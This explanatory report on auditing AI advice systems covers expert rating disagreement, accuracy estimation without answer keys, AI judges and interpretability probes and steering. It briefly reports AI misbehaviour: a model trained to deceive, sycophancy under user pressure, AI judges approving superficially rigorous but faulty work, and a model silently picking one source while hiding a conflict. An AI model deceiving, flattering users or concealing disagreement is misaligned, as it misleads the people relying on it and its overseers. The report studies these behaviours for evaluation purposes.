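|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The examiners and the three main AI judges all noticed the missing section but disagreed about how much it mattered. Examiner A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable. Examiners B and C gave credit for an argument that covered the same content without naming the section.

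Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave the disputed answers an average of at least 5, in or near the range B and C used. These 22 included large and small models from several companies. Three others averaged between 4.5 and 5. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, and only on two of the three disputed answers. Its marks across all 15 answers had a correlation of just 0.22 with A's, so no AI judge consistently reproduced the strict reading.

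An auditor who used only AI judges could therefore miss a real disagreement between experts. Choosing the AI judge that best matches the examiners' average would make this more likely, because two of the three examiners were lenient, so a strict judge would match the average poorly.

The sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' alpha runs from −0.09 to 0.71. The three disputed answers have the same omission, so they are mostly one disagreement repeated three times. Only one examiner took the strict view, which the marking rules allow, and we can't tell from this study how many other Thai examiners share it. Examiner A also marked the other 12 answers slightly lower than B and C did, so general strictness may explain a little of the gap.

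The Bar Council could investigate further by deciding how many marks to deduct for a missing section and asking the examiners to mark the answers again. If their marks then agreed, the gap in the rules would explain why they had differed. If examiner A objected to the new rule, the examiners would also disagree in principle about what good legal reasoning requires. A rubric for housing advice could have a similar gap if it didn't specify how to mark an answer that explains written notice correctly but doesn't cite the law.

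### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Some questions have a right answer that the auditor doesn't know. For example, a cited judgment either supports a claim or doesn't, but finding out may take hours of reading. If three lawyers each quickly check the same citations, the auditor can estimate each lawyer's accuracy from how often they agree.

Let p₁ be the probability that lawyer 1 is right, and let a₁₂ be how often lawyers 1 and 2 agree. Suppose the lawyers make mistakes independently, and each is as accurate on sound citations as on unsound ones. On a yes-or-no question, two lawyers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

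a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives:

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The other two pairs give equations of the same form. Multiplying the two that involve lawyer 1 and dividing by the third removes p₂ and p₃:

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

Suppose lawyers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of citations, lawyers 1 and 3 on 66%, and lawyers 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. Its square root is 0.8, so p₁ is 0.90. The same method gives 0.80 for lawyer 2 and 0.70 for lawyer 3. The equations would also hold if the lawyers were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the auditor has to assume they do better than guessing.

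The estimate needs a lot of data. With 200 citations, the margin of error on the 0.90 would be about 11 percentage points. The estimate also depends on each lawyer being as accurate on sound citations as on unsound ones. Three lawyers who approved everything would always agree, so the formula would give each of them an accuracy of 100% even if 30% of the citations were unsound. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023) explains that to drop this assumption, the auditor has to count how often each of the eight possible combinations of yes and no votes occurs. Those counts are enough to estimate the share of sound citations and each lawyer's error rates on sound and unsound citations.

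Statisticians call this approach a latent class model because the correct category of each item is hidden ("latent"). The best-known version, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, can handle many raters and more than two categories. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation for AI raters. The calculation can start by treating the majority vote as correct. A computer uses these provisional answers to estimate how often each rater mistakes one category for another. It then uses those error rates to estimate how likely each answer is to be right, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

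The result can differ from a majority vote. Suppose half of all citations are sound, and the lawyers' accuracies are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70. The best lawyer rejects a citation and the other two accept it. The probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054 if the citation is unsound and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.056 if it is sound. A majority vote would accept the citation, but under the model the probability that it is sound is only about 0.51, so someone should read the judgment.

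Hui and Walter showed in 1980 how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests by giving both to two groups of patients with different rates of disease. An auditor could do the same with two lawyers who check citations from an old and a new version of the assistant. For each version, the auditor counts how often both lawyers accept a citation, only the first does, or only the second does. These six counts are enough to estimate six unknowns: the share of unsound citations in each version and two error rates for each lawyer. This works only if the versions differ in their share of unsound citations, each lawyer's error rates are the same for both versions, and the lawyers make mistakes independently.

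### When raters share mistakes

Lawyers who trained together may have learned the same outdated rule. Suppose the three lawyers still have accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, but lawyers 2 and 3 share so many mistakes that they agree 80% of the time instead of 62%. The formula for lawyer 1 becomes:

(2p₁ − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.60 = 0.256

This gives lawyer 1 an estimated accuracy of about 0.75, although the true accuracy is still 0.90. It also raises the estimate for lawyer 2 from 0.80 to 0.97, so lawyer 1 now appears to be the least accurate lawyer instead of the most accurate.

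Shared mistakes sometimes produce an impossible estimate. If lawyers 1 and 2 were the ones who shared mistakes, and agreed 90% of the time, the formula would give lawyer 1 an accuracy of 102%. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (2024) describes this kind of check. With a fourth rater, the auditor can also compare the results from different groups of three, as *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) suggests. Suppose a fourth lawyer is 85% accurate and makes independent mistakes. Lawyer 1's accuracy is estimated at 90% in both groups that include the fourth lawyer, but at 75% in the group with lawyers 2 and 3. This conflict shows that somebody's mistakes are not independent. However, if all four lawyers had learned the same outdated rule, the groups might agree on the wrong figure.

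AI judges share many mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine judges on a panel were wrong together on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent judges. Using judges from several providers may not help much, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within a single provider.

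Models also tend to make the same mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

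Polling several models can still help on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that consensus between different models can outperform a specially trained checker on reasoning problems, and attributes this to the models' errors being less correlated. But *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found that polling gave no consistent gain in accuracy on five tests of truthfulness, even when it cost 25 times as much as asking once.

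An auditor can rely less on assumptions about errors by having a careful expert research a random sample of the items. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) points out that corrections based on such a sample stay valid even if the raters are unreliable, because their validity depends on how the auditor drew the sample.

### Hidden answers and contested questions

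All these models assume that each item has one right answer, and *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) states this explicitly. The assumption is reasonable for a citation that nobody has had time to check, but not for a question on which good lawyers defend different answers.

Suppose two tenants' lawyers and one landlords' lawyer decide whether tenants should withhold rent in 100 borderline cases. The tenants' lawyers agree with each other 90% of the time, and the landlords' lawyer agrees with each of them 60% of the time. The formula gives the tenants' lawyers an accuracy of 95% and the landlords' lawyer 61%. With two landlords' lawyers and one tenants' lawyer, and the same rates of agreement, the landlords' lawyers would get the 95%, because the model only measures who has the majority on the panel. Similarly, the model would tend to treat examiner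 A's low marks in the Thai study as mistakes.

Before using one of these models, the auditor should therefore ask the experts whether more research could settle each question. If it could, the model can help estimate the answer. If not, the auditor should report how the experts divided and why. The auditor might then ask them for every answer they consider reasonable.

Dawid and Skene's model also assumes that answers fall into separate categories, such as sound and unsound. *AGORA* (2026) shows that when quality varies along a continuous scale, the model loses some accuracy no matter how many items the auditor collects. This could matter for advice, which is often somewhat good or somewhat bad.

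### Rewarding honest answers

Reviewers may also hide their opinions. Reciprocal scoring is one of several methods that reward honesty without an answer key. In peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser described in 2005, people earn more when their answers help predict what others will say.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, asks each person for an answer and for a prediction of how the others will answer. As Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, explain, an answer earns a higher score if it is more common than the group predicted:

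score for an answer = log(actual share / predicted share)

People also earn points for accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of a large group of lawyers call a piece of advice harmful, but the group had predicted 25%. A lawyer who says "harmful" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, while one who says "acceptable" scores log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. This encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so they can expect their honest answer to be more common than the group predicted.

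The guarantee applies to large groups whose members start with the same expectations and differ only in what they have learned since. A panel of nine lawyers who represent landlords or tenants meets neither condition. The method also rewards people for saying what they believe, even if that belief is wrong.

Researchers have recently tried both methods on language models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction, scoring each model's answer by how much it helped another model predict a third model's answer. They trained one model to deceive, then retrained it to give answers with high scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, although the model that calculated the scores was about 60 times smaller. In separate tests, ordinary AI judges did worse than guessing at spotting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while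 peer prediction worked even when the gap was over 100 times. Their proofs don't cover models that collude.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model to resist pressure from users. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure on 4% of true-or-false questions, down from 23%, and its accuracy under pressure rose from 80% to 93%.

The questions in both experiments had known answers, which the researchers withheld during training and used only to check the results. Neither experiment shows how well these methods would work on a contested question.

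## Using AI judges to extend an expert panel

Three lawyers who each spend five minutes on an answer would need a combined 1,250 hours to review 5,000 answers. An AI judge, a language model that grades an AI system's answers, could mark all 5,000 in a few hours at a fraction of the cost. It can also mark answers from systems that appear after the experts have finished, as in the law professors study. But an auditor can't rely on its marks without comparing them with experts' marks on the same kind of answers.

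The lawyers therefore rate a random sample of the housing assistant's answers before the judge does. Suppose they rate 300. The auditor uses 100 of these to write and adjust the judge's instructions, and holds out the other 200 until the instructions are final. The judge then marks the held-out answers, and the auditor compares its marks with the lawyers' ratings to decide whether the judge is good enough and to correct its estimates. If the auditor rewrites the instructions after seeing these results, the judge needs to be tested again on new answers.

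The lawyers should keep rating answers, because the judge's accuracy can change whenever someone updates the assistant or the judge. If they rate another 50 random answers each month, the auditor will have a new sample of 200 every four months. The auditor should also have the judge score some answers several times, because *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) found that AI judges score the same item inconsistently across runs.

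### Prediction-powered inference

Suppose the judge accepts 90% of the 5,000 answers. On the 200 held-out answers, the lawyers accept 78% and the judge accepts 88%, so the judge is 10 percentage points too generous by the lawyers' standard. Prediction-powered inference uses this gap to correct the judge's overall figure:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all answers + (lawyers' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

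= 90% + (78% − 88%) = 80%

The result is higher than the lawyers' own 78% because the judge accepted a slightly smaller share of answers in the sample than overall. This suggests the sample happened to contain slightly worse answers than average.

The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the lawyers disagree about individual answers. Suppose the 200 answers divide like this:

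| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers accept | 152 | 4 |
| Lawyers reject | 24 | 20 |

The difference between the lawyers' verdict and the judge's is −1 for 24 answers, 1 for four and 0 for the rest. Its average is −0.10 and its variance is 28/200 − 0.10² = 0.13. The 95% margin of error is therefore 1.96 × √(0.13/200), or about 5 points. With the lawyers' 200 ratings alone, it would be 5.7 points. In this example, the judge's 5,000 marks improve the estimate about as much as 64 more ratings from the lawyers would.

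A judge that agrees with the lawyers more often narrows the margin of error further, while one that disagrees too often can widen it. If the judge and the lawyers disagreed about 60 of the 200 answers instead of 28, and the overall rates stayed the same, the margin would be about 7.5 points. The auditor would then do better to ignore the judge and report the lawyers' 78%.

The correction also applies only to the overall rate. The judge still accepts 24 of the 44 answers that the lawyers reject. If the auditor sent the lawyers only the answers the judge rejected, they would never see roughly 600 bad answers among the 4,500 it accepted.

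The method corrects the estimate towards the lawyers' verdict, which may be wrong. Suppose 5% of the answers rely on an outdated rule, and neither the lawyers nor the judge notices. If the lawyers are right about everything else, only 75% of the answers are sound, but the corrected estimate is still 80%. More ratings from the same lawyers would narrow the margin of error around the wrong figure. On contested questions, 80% is only the share that these lawyers would accept, and a panel with more landlords' lawyers might accept 65%.

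### Comparing two versions of the assistant

An auditor who compares two versions of the assistant needs a separate correction for each. Suppose the judge accepts 84% of the old version's answers and 92% of the new version's. Lawyers check 200 answers from each and find that the judge's acceptance rate is 4 points too high for the old version and 12 points too high for the new one, perhaps because the new one writes longer answers. Both corrected rates are 80%, so the apparent improvement disappears. If each corrected rate has a margin of error of 5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 7.

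*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) reports a distortion of this kind. Six models answered questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, under six different prompts. An automatic scorer, which passed difficult cases to an AI judge, decided whether each reply made an unsupported claim. The scorer's overall F1 score was 0.916, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of replies with unsupported claims that the scorer flags with the share of its flags that are right. But the share of replies without unsupported claims that it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. The samples for each prompt were small, so chance could explain much of this range.

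A larger test used 300 matched cases. By the scorer's ratings, telling a model that it surely knew the answer produced 9.3 percentage points more unsupported claims than a neutral request to reconsider. By the ratings of a second AI rater, which Crayton used as the reference, the difference was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment shows that a comparison can depend on the choice of AI rater, but it can't show which rater was right because no people rated these replies.

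Crayton also warns that corrections such as prediction-powered inference need reference ratings that represent the cases under study. The scorer's F1 was only 0.669 in a sample with extra difficult cases. An auditor who asked lawyers to check only the most worrying answers would get the wrong correction for the assistant's ordinary answers.

### Asking for every reasonable rating

Even a random sample of expert ratings can lead the auditor to choose the wrong judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of asking for a rating. In forced choice, raters must pick one option even if they think several are reasonable. In the other, they mark every reasonable option.

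Suppose lawyers think that 60 of 100 answers are clearly acceptable, 10 are clearly harmful and 30 could reasonably go either way. If they must label every answer acceptable or harmful, they label those 30 acceptable. Judge A sorts the answers into the same three groups as the lawyers, but labels the 30 harmful when it must choose. Judge B classifies no answers as ambiguous. It labels the 30 acceptable, along with five of the 10 that the lawyers consider clearly harmful.

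With forced choice, judge A agrees with the lawyers on 70 answers and judge B on 95, so the auditor would pick judge B. But suppose the city wants to review all 40 answers that a lawyer could reasonably call harmful. Judge A finds all of them if the auditor asks it for every reasonable rating, while judge B finds five.

More forced-choice data wouldn't solve this problem. If 60% of lawyers choose "acceptable" and 40% choose "harmful", they may disagree firmly, or they may all think both ratings are reasonable and lean slightly one way or the other. Guerdan and colleagues prove that nobody can work out from the choices alone which ratings people found reasonable, unless the instructions say what to choose when more than one rating fits.

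The researchers tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, covering qualities such as relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. The judges selected by the usual validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using every reasonable rating, though in some cases both methods picked the same judge. The researchers didn't have people's full sets of reasonable ratings, so they modelled a range of possibilities. They could ask the AI judges for both a single rating and every reasonable rating, and the judges differed widely in how they handled ambiguity. On one fluency task, the estimated chance that a judge which had chosen "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53%.

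The simplest remedy is to add an option such as "either rating is reasonable" and explain when to use it. An auditor who already has forced-choice ratings can ask the lawyers to rate some answers with and without this option, then use the results to adjust the remaining ratings. In the experiments, 100 answers rated both ways worked almost as well as full information. The method needs a fixed list of options, so it doesn't apply directly to marks out of 100.

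### AI judges on German law exams

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 45 free-text answers to 15 new problems in German law. People wrote 15 of the answers unaided and 15 with AI help, and AI systems wrote the other 15. Three reviewers used a ten-part rubric to mark each answer out of 100, without knowing where it came from.

On average, the highest and lowest marks for the same answer were 23.9 points apart, on a scale where 50 is a pass. In an earlier study by Hufeld, which the researchers cite, 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams on a scale from 0 to 18, and the highest and lowest grades for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. When experts disagree this much, an AI judge can differ from any one of them and still be as reliable as a typical reviewer.

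Nagl and colleagues used a substitution test developed by Calderon and colleagues to check whether an AI judge could replace one of the reviewers. The test leaves out one reviewer at a time and compares how close the judge's marks and the omitted reviewer's marks are to those of the remaining reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give an answer 50, 60 and 74, and the judge gives it 58. When the test leaves out the third reviewer, the judge's 58 is closer than that reviewer's 74 to both remaining marks.

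The test repeats this comparison across all the answers the reviewer marked. The judge wins against that reviewer if the evidence shows the reviewer's advantage, if any, is less than 15 percentage points. This margin makes the test easier for the judge because it is cheaper than a person. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the reviewers.

The table shows how many of the five reviewers each judge beat on the 30 answers that people wrote, alone or with AI help. It also shows how far the judge's average mark was above or below the reviewers' average.

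| Judge | Reviewers beaten, human-written answers | Average gap, human-written | Average gap, AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 3 of 5 (pass) | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 5 (pass) | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 of 5 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 of 5 | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 5 | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0 of 5 | +8.7 | +16.7 |

No judge passed on the AI-written answers. GPT-5.4-mini beat none of the reviewers and Opus 4.7 beat one. These failures are weak evidence on their own, because each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of the AI-written answers and a win on the test requires strong evidence. The judges also might not repeat their passes with more answers. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 answers per reviewer.

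Other results suggest that the judges did worse on AI-written answers. The correlation between GPT-5.4-mini's marks and the reviewers' average was 0.76 on human-written answers but 0.64 on AI-written ones. Relative to the reviewers, five of the six judges marked AI-written answers more generously than human-written ones. An auditor of AI advice should therefore validate the judge on AI-written answers, ideally from the assistant being audited.

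GPT-5.4-mini's average gap was zero because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Its mark for a human-written answer was typically about 11 points above or below the reviewers' average. Such a judge can estimate an average over many answers, but it shouldn't decide whether a particular answer is safe to give a tenant.

The six judges agreed much more closely about which AI systems were best than about how good they were. Nagl and colleagues ranked 12 AI systems using each judge, and GPT-5.4-mini's ranking had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with those of the other five. But Qwen3.5 passed 88% of these systems' answers, while GPT-5.4-mini passed 62%. After the researchers subtracted each judge's average difference from the reviewers, Qwen3.5's figure was 58% and GPT-5.4-mini's was 62%. An auditor needs this correction more when checking whether the assistant meets a minimum standard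 than when only comparing versions of it.

### Answers that look rigorous

An AI judge can also accept work that only looks careful. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had experts with PhDs check 300 AI solutions to hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The experts looked for solutions that skipped an essential step, for instance by guessing an answer and checking only that it seemed to fit. Three AI judges, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, then looked for the same fault. Their majority vote missed 39% of the solutions the experts had found faulty and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound ones.

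The researchers found that an earlier, single AI judge made mistakes when it assessed whether a solution looked like a proper derivation, while the experts checked whether the decisive steps were there. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1867.

A legal answer could claim, "No later decision has overturned this case." A judge that sees only the answer may give credit for that sentence, while a lawyer would look up the later decisions. The auditor can reduce this risk by giving the judge access to a case database and requiring it to quote the passage that supports each decisive step.

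Better instructions can't fully replace expertise. Ren and colleagues found that many of the remaining mistakes came from judges that couldn't do the underlying science. The panel missed 24% of the faulty solutions in mathematics but 56% in chemistry. Only one expert labelled each solution, so some of these misses may be the expert's mistakes. Legal reasoning may also be harder to divide into decisive steps than a calculation, which would make a judge's approval harder to check.

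### Errors the judge shares with the assistant

The judge and the assistant may have learned the same mistake, especially if they use the same underlying model. Suppose 100 of the assistant's answers contain a serious error, and 50 of these wrongly say that tenants don't need to give written notice. A judge that normally catches 80% of errors would find 80 of them. If it has learned the same mistake about notice, it catches none of those 50 and 80% of the other 50, so it finds only 40.

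The auditor could add two more judges and take a majority vote. If all three share the mistaken belief but their other mistakes are independent, the majority finds about 45 of the 100 errors. A majority vote of 99 such judges still couldn't find more than 50.

Real judges also share mistakes unrelated to one particular belief. If the correlation between judges' errors is 0.39, as in the study of nine judges, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39).

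Ren and colleagues likewise found that voting helped very little. On the 180 solutions they used to develop their method, the best single judge had a Cohen's kappa of 0.529 with the experts, compared with 0.547 for the panel of three. Replacing one of the three with a weaker model from another company lowered kappa to 0.464 or 0.439. These figures measure agreement with experts, not how often a judge shared a misconception with the model it was marking, but they do show that the panel's remaining errors were not random slips that a vote would remove.

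As a precaution, Ren and colleagues didn't let a model judge its own solutions. This left only two judges for those solutions and reduced the panel's agreement with the experts from 77.7% to 75.4%. They accepted the lower agreement to make comparisons between models fairer. An auditor of a single assistant could instead look for an equally capable judge from a different developer, although that judge may still make some of the same mistakes as the assistant.

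Adding a different source of information helps more than adding another similar judge. A judge given the current housing code can find the notice requirement even if it learned the wrong rule in training. The lawyers' review of a random sample also helps. If they recognise the error about notice, prediction-powered inference will include it in the corrected error rate, although the judge will still approve the individual answers that contain it.

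### Choosing what to give the judge

An AI judge is easiest to defend when the criterion is explicit and experts apply it consistently, such as whether an answer tells the tenant to give written notice. If lawyers agree with one another on 97% of answers and the judge agrees with them on 96%, the judge can count how many of the 5,000 answers omit this advice while the lawyers keep checking a random sample. The AI judge can also check whether a court judgment supports the point an answer cites it for, if the AI has the full text and has passed a test on examples that lawyers have read.

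The case for using AI judges is much weaker when the question is whether one damp bedroom justifies withholding rent. If lawyers agree with each other only 60% of the time, an AI judge that agrees with them 60% of the time might be as reliable as a lawyer, or it might just side with the majority. In the Thai exam study, no AI judge consistently reproduced the strict examiner's reading. The auditor could write separate instructions for a tenants' judge and a landlords' judge, but would have to test each against lawyers from that side.

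An AI judge can't settle whether the council should cap rents. Its preference would be another opinion, probably one resembling the assistant's, and no set of expert ratings could show that it was right. The auditor can still ask the judge narrower questions, such as whether the advice mentions each argument the expert panel listed. The panel still has to decide whether the advice gives those arguments reasonable weight.

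## Examining the model's internals

Suppose the housing assistant has passed its paired tests, giving tenants the same advice whether their names sound English or foreign, and a panel of lawyers has approved its answers. The auditor still can't tell why the assistant gave that advice. It may have ignored the names, or it may have reacted to them in ways that cancelled out. The auditor also can't tell whether the model holds information about ethnicity that could affect its advice if the city changed the assistant's instructions. The tests also cover only the kinds of question that somebody asked. An auditor with access to the model's internals can investigate all three problems, although the results are often hard to interpret.

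### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a fact about the input from the activations alone.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a layer produces only two numbers. Over many questions, they average (3, 5) when the tenant's name sounds foreign and (1, 5) when it sounds English. A probe could classify the name as foreign-sounding whenever the first number is above 2. If the probe is correct on about 95% of new questions, compared with about 50% for random guessing, the layer contains information about the name.

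A successful probe doesn't show that the assistant uses the information. The name is in the question, so some trace of it will almost certainly reach the activations. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent either, because the model may store it in a form that the probe is too simple to detect.

Casper and colleagues describe a case where a failed probe would still be useful. An auditor worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics, and no number of neutral answers can rule this out. But if a probe couldn't predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the auditor would have stronger evidence that the chatbot doesn't tailor its answers to users' politics.

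Steering tests whether information in the activations can change the answer. The auditor subtracts the other average from the average for foreign-sounding names, which gives (2, 0) in the example. The auditor then adds this difference to the activations while the model works on a new question. Adding it once to (1, 5) gives (3, 5), which is typical of a foreign-sounding name. Adding it ten times gives (21, 5), which a real question probably wouldn't produce.

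### Equal approvals, different activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) used steering to study a model's internals in a paired test of mortgage decisions, reported in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a preliminary Bank of England paper. They wrote 1,500 pairs of fictional US applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white name. They made Gemma 3 12B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, either approve or deny each application.

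An auditor who looked only at the model's outputs would have found no sign of racial bias. The model approved 27.27% of the applicants with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. It treated the two applicants differently in only 22 pairs, favouring the white name in 12 and the Black name in 10. With so few differences, the true gap in approval rates is probably less than three-quarters of a percentage point in either direction.

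The researchers then measured the average difference between the activations for the two sets of names. Its length grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. The activations themselves also grew, and the difference was only about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46.

For the steering test, the researchers took 32 approved applications with white names and pushed the model's activations towards the pattern for Black names. Adding 40 times the average difference between the two groups in layers 18 to 24 turned almost all the approvals into denials. The same push in early or late layers had little effect.

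Steering approved applications with Black names towards the white pattern produced few denials, and steering denied applications in either direction produced few approvals. In a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on applications with Black names instead. A third, Llama 3.1 8B, became incoherent under steering before its decisions changed reliably. Each model approved applications with Black and white names at similar rates, so an auditor couldn't have predicted these differences from the outputs.

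Steering failed in Gemma's late layers, so the large differences there might have been meaningless. To test this, Tripathy and Buckmann added the average difference from layer 46 at layer 24. Adding ten times this difference reversed every approval. They conclude that the late layers still carry a signal that could affect the decision, but the model has learned not to use it there. However, the difference from layer 46 is longer than layer 24's own, so it changes the activations more when both are multiplied by ten.

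The control experiment has a similar weakness. When both names in a pair came from the same racial group, the average difference was much smaller, and steering with it reversed far fewer decisions. This suggests that the signal involves race rather than just any change of name. But the smaller difference was multiplied by the same number, so the push was weaker, which could also explain why fewer decisions were reversed. The lopsided results are better evidence that the direction of the push matters, because an equally strong push the other way did little.

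The researchers could not trace the signal to any named feature. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that describe activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature matches an idea a person would recognise. The features that differed most between the two sets of names had no apparent link to race. The information may be spread over many features, or the tools, with about 16,000 features each, may have been too coarse. An auditor who searched only for a race feature could have wrongly concluded that the model held no information about race.

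### What a signal could do and what it does

A decision reversed by steering doesn't show that race affects decisions in normal use. Suppose a model approves any application that scores above zero, and a Black name lowers the score by 1. An applicant who would otherwise score 30 is still approved with a Black name, at 29. Steering that adds 40 times the name's effect lowers the score to −10 and reverses the decision. Tripathy and Buckmann showed that Gemma's decisions can respond to a signal related to race, but their paired test suggests that in normal use, with these instructions, the signal makes almost no difference.

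Strong steering can also make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. At layer 24, adding 40 times the average difference changes the activations by about 40% of their size. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push activations outside their natural range. Sometimes this is harmless, but it can also activate normally dormant pathways. *Why Steering Works* (2026) adds that the further steering pushes activations from their usual region, the less reliable the output becomes. That could be what happened to Llama.

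Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to see how often an intervention gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test sentences, but an intervention could activate them. In one task, the models chose between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers used an automated search to find the most effective direction for the intervention. For three of the four types of pathway, 81% to 100% of the successes from this search relied mainly on the planted pathways.

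In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on unusually high or low activity in individual units. That is only partly reassuring, because the same check caught almost none of the planted pathways that kept each unit within its normal range. Liu and Chen also steered with at most five times the average difference, so their result provides little evidence about steering with 40 times that difference.

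An auditor can learn more about normal use by removing a signal than by adding to it. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that hiring tests produced racial and gender gaps of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. Neutralising the directions associated with race and gender in the model's activations cut the gaps to below 2.5%, which is good evidence that those signals contributed to them.

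Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, tested five open models on mortgage applications that stated the applicant's race. On average, the models suggested interest rates 0.05 to 0.32 percentage points higher for Black applicants. Steering against the bias reduced racial gaps by a third on average. Tripathy and Buckmann's main test had almost no gap to reduce.

A signal that has no effect today could still matter if the instructions change. Tripathy and Buckmann had another AI model search for instructions that didn't mention race but would make Gemma discriminate. One set of instructions it found was to favour applicants whose overall presentation, including their name and region, resembled that of successful past borrowers. With these instructions, Gemma approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10% of those with Black names. The weakest of the four searches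 produced a gap of less than two percentage points.

This may be the paper's most useful result for a bank. An auditor could check for it without access to the model's internals by repeating the paired test with the bank's own instructions.

### Silently picking a side

On a contested question, an auditor also wants to know whether the assistant hides a disagreement. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a small model, Qwen 0.8B, questions that each came with two documents supporting incompatible answers, and told it to point out any conflict. For example, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989.

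Across 1,500 questions, the model pointed out the conflict in 35.3% of its answers, including the 22.4% in which it also declined to choose a side. In 47% of answers it simply picked one document's version, and the rest were weak or cut off.

Assefa and Cho found a pattern in the activations that showed almost perfectly which document the model was following. The pattern was clearest around the words that gave the answer, so it offered little advance warning. Steering gave better evidence that the pattern affected the model's choice. The model normally chose the second document about half the time. Steering in one direction raised this to 75% and steering in the other lowered it to 32%, while steering in a random direction made almost no difference.

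A different pattern, in a later layer, was linked to whether the model mentioned the conflict. The researchers tested it on 109 questions that the model couldn't answer without the documents and where it had failed to mention the conflict. Steering with this pattern got the model to acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 cases. Adding a second pattern, which steered it away from settling on one side, raised the number to 46. In 27 of those 46 cases, the model left the question open. It still gave a one-sided answer to 56 of the 109 questions.

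The experiment used short factual questions, and an AI judge decided which answers mentioned the conflict. In a second small model, Gemma 3 1B, steering changed the chosen document in only 28 of 960 tests, compared with two for a random push. The researchers demonstrated disclosure steering only in Qwen. Larger models may handle conflicting evidence differently.

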